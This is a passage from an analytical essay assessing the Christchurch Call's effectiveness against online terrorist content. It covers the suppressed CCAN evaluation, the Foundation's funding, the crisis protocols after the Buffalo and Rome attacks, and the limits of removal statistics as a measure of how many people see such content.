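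These arguments against publication are much weaker against giving a few vetted reviewers access. BSR itself suggested for Lantern that some information could go only to a select group. For GIFCT, Allison-Hope and colleagues thought the most practical first step was to compare the hashes with a separate collection of known terrorist material, such as the one kept by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. Reviewers could do this without asking companies to hand over any files. The comparison would confirm many correct entries, but an entry with no match could be either a mistake or a terrorist file missing from the collection. A reviewer would still have to see the original to find out which.

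## Whether the promises are kept and whether extremist content fell

Judging the Call requires asking separately whether supporters did what they promised, whether they did it because of the Call, and whether fewer people saw TVEC as a result. A company can promise something it would have done anyway, and supporters could carry out all 25 commitments without reducing the number of people who see TVEC.

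### The evaluation of ten supporters

In May 2022 CCAN, the Call's civil society network, began a pilot evaluation of ten supporters. Six were governments (Australia, Canada, France, India, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) and four were companies (Google with YouTube, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter). Crump obtained the list from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet through a freedom of information request (*Christchurch Call pressured its advisory network not to release critical reports*, 2024). The department described the project as independent and said CCAN used its own design and resources.

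CCAN sent surveys to the signatories and did desk research. These methods can show what policies a government or company has adopted, but much less about how a company's moderators treat actual posts. In September 2022 Badii and colleagues reported the first findings, which were that supporters needed to connect their policies more closely to the Call, show more clearly that they had checked for harm to human rights, and engage more meaningfully with civil society.

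Objections began when CCAN showed supporters the draft reports. According to the Internet Governance Project, then a CCAN member, they came from people in governments and companies who were more senior than those who had dealt with the evaluation. CCAN heard that if it published the reports, some countries would stop engaging with it and relations with others would become "more senior, more formal and more strained". A majority of members then voted to "bury" the reports, as the project put it, and the project left CCAN on 9 November 2023.

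The official account is milder but does not contradict the main facts. The department told Crump that the Call's secretariat had worried that publication could undermine trust among supporters. The department described the vote as a decision to publish "a fuller summary of key findings and recommendations". It refused to release the objections because supporters had sent them in confidence and publishing them could harm New Zealand's foreign relations, so outsiders cannot tell whether supporters were correcting mistakes in the drafts or trying to avoid embarrassment.

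The Christchurch Call Advisory Network's *Christchurch Call evaluation report* (2023) presents the Call as an influential body for bringing people together. But its central finding, which Crump quotes, is that it was "much harder to find evidence" that supporters had carried out their commitments "beyond declarations of intent". Supporters rarely labelled their work as a response to the Call, which made its impact difficult to measure.

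Canada is a partial exception. Public Safety Canada's *The Government of Canada's Contributions to the Christchurch Call 2022-2023* lists the government's work under the Call's name, including funding it announced at the 2022 summit. But the government is reporting on its own work, and announcing funding is only the first step in carrying out a commitment.

The Internet Governance Project argued that states have no real incentive to improve because nobody enforces the commitments, and that too many civil society groups keep quiet to protect their access to governments. Its founder, Milton Mueller, told New Zealand radio that taking part had become "pointless".

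The project is at least right about incentives. The Call has no penalties, so publicity is nearly the only pressure critics can put on a supporter that does nothing. A summary that covers ten supporters together puts little pressure on any of them, because readers cannot tell which of them have acted.

Leaders at the November 2023 summit endorsed a new evaluation process, this time involving governments, companies and civil society. In 2024, a spokesperson for the Call cited this process as proof that the Call was still committed to evaluation. Three years after the summit, neither the founding governments nor the Foundation appears to have published any results from the evaluation.

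### What a voluntary pledge can reach

The backers' main reply on enforcement is that a voluntary pledge can include companies and countries that no single law covers. In *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding*, Wolbers (2024) argues that democracies cannot easily ban "lawful but awful" speech, and that officials in one country cannot effectively police a network designed to cross borders. Wolbers concludes that like-minded governments have to work with each other and with companies. Wolbers used to work for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

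Paul Ash, the Foundation's chief executive, made a similar case in The Spinoff's *What does Mark Zuckerberg's big pivot mean for the Christchurch Call?* (2025). In his experience, when companies or governments act alone, the results are generally worse for free expression and for dealing with the content. He also pointed out that the Call is unusual in asking something of governments as well as companies.

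Ash gave an example of how the Call works without legal force. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, and cut its moderation staff, the Christchurch video appeared there somewhat more often. The Call's staff contacted X directly and found it "responsive" in removing the copies. This work is useful, but it depends on X remaining willing to respond.

British regulation now requires platforms to prepare for crises in a way that the Call only invited them to. The communications regulator, Ofcom, already had legal powers over video-sharing sites based in the country when a gunman livestreamed an attack in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022. Ofcom raised concerns with one of them, BitChute, about its moderation and its tools for reporting videos, and BitChute improved its measures. In 2026, according to an article carried by Newswav, Ofcom told platforms they must have a plan to stop illegal content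 spreading in a crisis such as a terrorist attack.

Laws and pledges can coexist, and Ofcom consulted the Call's staff about the Buffalo attack. But the backers' argument works best for large companies that care about their reputation and operate in many countries, and a pledge has no effect on a site whose owner does not want to sign it.

### The move to a privately funded Foundation

New Zealand stopped funding the Call on 30 June 2024, and the Foundation took over the next day. The Office of the Prime Minister's cabinet paper *The Prime Minister's Special Envoy for the Christchurch Call* (2023) had proposed spending up to NZ$625,000 over two financial years to speed up the work, so that sum was probably not the Call's whole budget. The Charities Register's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* shows income of about NZ$3.7 million and spending of about NZ$2.3 million for the year to March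 2025.

At the launch, the Foundation announced pledges from "members of the Call Community and philanthropic donors". Lynch (2024), a New Zealand journalist, noted that the Call's website did not name them. Wolbers said the Foundation relied on charities and on technology companies such as Meta and Microsoft.

Wolbers welcomed the change for three reasons. Independence would stop governments or the United Nations from dominating the Call. It would also follow the path of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names and began as a government project. And companies that had to pay would have "skin in the game", which would help separate those seeking real reform from those seeking good publicity.

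The last argument is the weakest. Wolbers concedes that critics consider the cost trivial for the largest companies, and that Meta has carried out only 71% of the Oversight Board's recommendations despite giving the board more than $280 million. The money also creates a conflict of interest. Meta and Microsoft were among the ten supporters that CCAN evaluated, so the Foundation, which needs their donations, has a reason to avoid a critical report on them. The old arrangement had a similar conflict, because New Zealand and France ran the secretariat while CCAN was evaluating them.

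Badiei also looked to ICANN but asked for more. ICANN's stakeholder groups have written roles and help choose its board through appointments and a nominating committee. Badiei wanted the Call's community to have at least a say in choosing the Foundation's board, and wanted the Foundation's rules to give civil society a clear role, with a formal commitment to work with CCAN. Drawing on experience at ICANN, Badiei warned that others can easily set civil society aside when its role is unclear.

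Such rules would not have guaranteed publication of the evaluation, since CCAN's own members voted against it. But they might have made the vote easier to win, because members with a right to take part have less to fear from a government's threat to stop talking to them.

### What companies would have done anyway

The Call may not deserve the credit even where companies have clearly acted. In *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Howell (2024) argues that most of the real gains came from the platforms. The Call promoted a tool to help smaller platforms protect their users, but Google developed it. It also promoted an online portal on transparency initiatives, which came from a firm that Howell could not find among the Call's supporters or partners. Howell thinks it "highly likely" that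 both would have appeared without the Call.

Two examples cannot settle the matter, and who built a tool does not show why they built it. But the timing of other measures supports Howell. The large platforms created their shared hash database before the attack, and Facebook tightened its livestreaming rules just before the Call's launch. The attack itself gave companies a strong reason to act, because it brought bad publicity and the threat of new laws. Almost all the changes that backers attribute to the Call came after both the attack and the Call, so the effects of the two are very hard to separate.

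The Call has a better claim to credit for the crisis response protocols, which are procedures for governments and companies to alert one another while footage of an attack is spreading. MFAT counts three created since the Christchurch attack, run by the Call, GIFCT and the European Union. Companies could have written GIFCT's protocol without a summit, and GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) attributes it to the attack without mentioning the Call's influence. A protocol that also commits governments is harder to attribute to companies alone, but the European Union's suggests that governments had other ways to arrange one.

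### Crisis response from Christchurch to Rome

New Zealand officials consider how much harm the material could do to New Zealanders and how fast it is spreading, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *How NZ responds to online crises*. They then choose between ordinary handling, closer monitoring and a full crisis response, which connects to the three international protocols. The department gives the Christchurch attack as its example of a crisis, and the October 2019 attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, which the gunman also livestreamed, as its example for closer monitoring.

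In 2022, GIFCT's protocol applied only if an attack was under way, the attacker or an accomplice had filmed or streamed it, the footage showed murder or attempted murder, and the footage was on a member's platform or so widely available that it would inevitably spread. When these conditions were met, GIFCT alerted its members, told the affected government and let members share hashes of the footage. Before Buffalo, it had activated the protocol only twice, after Halle and after a 2020 shooting in Glendale, Arizona.

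Badii and colleagues wanted civil society to have a larger role in these responses, with an assessment of their effect on human rights at each stage. GIFCT reported an exercise on that subject in 2022, but an exercise cannot show which lawful posts companies remove in a real emergency.

The Buffalo gunman killed ten people and wounded three, most of them Black, and closely imitated the Christchurch attack. Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022) found that his live broadcast lasted less than two minutes and had at most 28 viewers. AP contrasted Twitch's two minutes with the 17 that Facebook had "needed" in 2019. The comparison understates the improvement, because Facebook acted only after the Christchurch broadcast had ended.

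Copies of the Buffalo attack footage still spread, and Ofcom reported that millions of people saw footage of the attack. The ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism and hate, found that it remained online for days despite the protocol. According to Fortune (2022), Twitter at first put some of the footage behind a warning and only later decided to remove it. GIFCT acknowledged that its database could not yet match links, so users of a member's platform could still point others to copies on outside sites. It planned to fix this within months.

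Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, concluded in the Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online* that the companies had repeated their 2019 failure. Ofcom, by contrast, credited the Call, GIFCT and similar schemes with a "notable impact" in reducing the spread of such footage since Christchurch, especially through their crisis protocols. But it warned that none was a complete answer while smaller services remained outside them.

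Ofcom's judgement is probably the best independent support the backers have. Ofcom reached it after more than 20 meetings with companies, researchers and officials, but made no formal findings of fact. The judgement also covers several schemes, so it does not show how much the Call contributed.

On 21 September 2026, GIFCT activated the successor to its 2022 protocol after what its *Incident Response* (2026) calls a violent extremist event in Rome. It alerted its members and the Italian government, and closed the incident 23 hours later. By then, members had added about 42 visually distinct items to the database, compared with about 870 after Buffalo. GIFCT's summary gives no figures for views. The system still works for passing on warnings, but the smaller number of items does not show that it worked better than it did after Buffalo.

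### Why removals and response times do not measure exposure

The number of items has varied widely, and depends partly on how many versions people make, how hard companies look and how much interest an attack attracts. Members added about 50 items after a shooting in Memphis in September 2022 (GIFCT, 2022) and hashes for a single video after an attack in April 2023 (GIFCT, 2023). GIFCT said the Buffalo count did not measure how far the footage had reached or how often people had viewed or uploaded it.

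Removal counts have the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform blocks most copies of a video at upload, and that each copy it misses gets 50 views:

| | First attack | Second attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies that users try to upload | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Copies blocked | 900 | 9,500 |
| Copies missed | 100 | 500 |
| Views of the missed copies | 5,000 | 25,000 |

The platform could truthfully report that it blocked ten times as many copies and that its success rate rose from 90% to 95%, even though five times as many people may have seen the video.

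Response times are also misleading because very few people watched the Christchurch and Buffalo attacks live, and almost everyone who saw the footage saw a copy. Ending a broadcast sooner helps because it leaves less footage to copy, but copies of a two-minute video of killing can still reach millions of people.

To measure exposure, researchers would need to know how often people view TVEC on both large and small sites before and after a policy change. The Call does not ask for this. Companies promised to report how much TVEC they find and remove, so a company could fully keep this promise without answering the most important question, which is whether people see less TVEC.

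About a year and a half after the launch, the governments of New Zealand and France used their *Christchurch Call community consultation* to ask supporters and others what they had done and how effective they thought the Call was. RNZ's *Has the Christchurch Call made any progress?* (2021) reports that 38% rated its effectiveness as average, a lukewarm result from a group that included the supporters themselves. These opinions are little evidence of what internet users saw. ICT4Peace, a foundation that had contributed to the Paris meeting, singled out two achievements from the consultation, the crisis protocols and the reform of GIFCT, which are both changes in how organisations work.

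RNZ also reported that the organisers shut journalists out of the 2021 summit and allowed New Zealand's reporters a total of two questions. That made it harder to check the supporters' claims of progress.

### What survives on gore websites

Some of the clearest evidence about what remains online comes from sites that collect videos of real violence. In *Gore and Violent Extremism*, a study for the research network VOX-Pol, Fisher and Bradley (2025) searched 24 of these sites and found more than 12,000 examples of terrorist material. Islamic State had produced the largest share. They also found hundreds of copies of the Christchurch, Buffalo and Halle livestreams, which together had tens of thousands of views.

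None of the 24 sites mentioned terrorism in its terms of service, and half had no public rules. Together they received about a million visits a month from Britain alone. Many such sites let visitors download videos or share them on social media, so the material can return to the platforms that removed it.

Hoverd, Salter and Veale (2020), in *The Christchurch Call: insecurity, democracy and digital media*, had predicted something like this. They compared the problem to "whack-a-mole", in which suppressing a threat in one place makes it pop up in another. The Buffalo attack shows why small audiences still matter. According to Ofcom, the gunman wrote in his diary that he first came across the Christchurch footage on the message board 4chan.

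The study does not prove that removing content from large platforms is useless. Tens of thousands of views is a small audience compared with the millions of people who saw the Buffalo footage, so pushing a video to obscure sites may greatly reduce its reach. Without earlier figures for the same sites, nobody can say how much of their content moved there because of the Call. Fisher and Bradley link the growth in visits since 2022 mainly to wars and other outbreaks of violence.

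This evidence shows that supporters have not eliminated TVEC, which the Call promises on its most ambitious reading. It does not refute the more modest claim that they have made TVEC harder to find. Luxon went further when he and Macron launched the Foundation in 2024, thanking Ardern for leading an initiative that "has curtailed violent extremism online". Their statement gives no figures to support this.

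### Ash's case for the crisis response protocol

Ash told The Spinoff in January 2025 that "we've never seen anything like Christchurch since", although many attackers had tried to imitate it. The claim is fair if he meant a long live broadcast that nobody stops, but much less convincing if he meant footage that reaches a huge audience, as the Buffalo video did.

By October 2026 Ash's public defence was more cautious. He worried that governments and companies were neglecting existing forums as money and attention moved to artificial intelligence, and he based his case for those forums on the crisis response protocol. The protocol is a sensible choice because it is in place, governments have built their own procedures around it, and Ofcom thought such arrangements had helped. But Ash wrote only that it is "intended" to deny terrorists the use of the internet, and he did not estimate how many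 people it had kept from seeing an attack.
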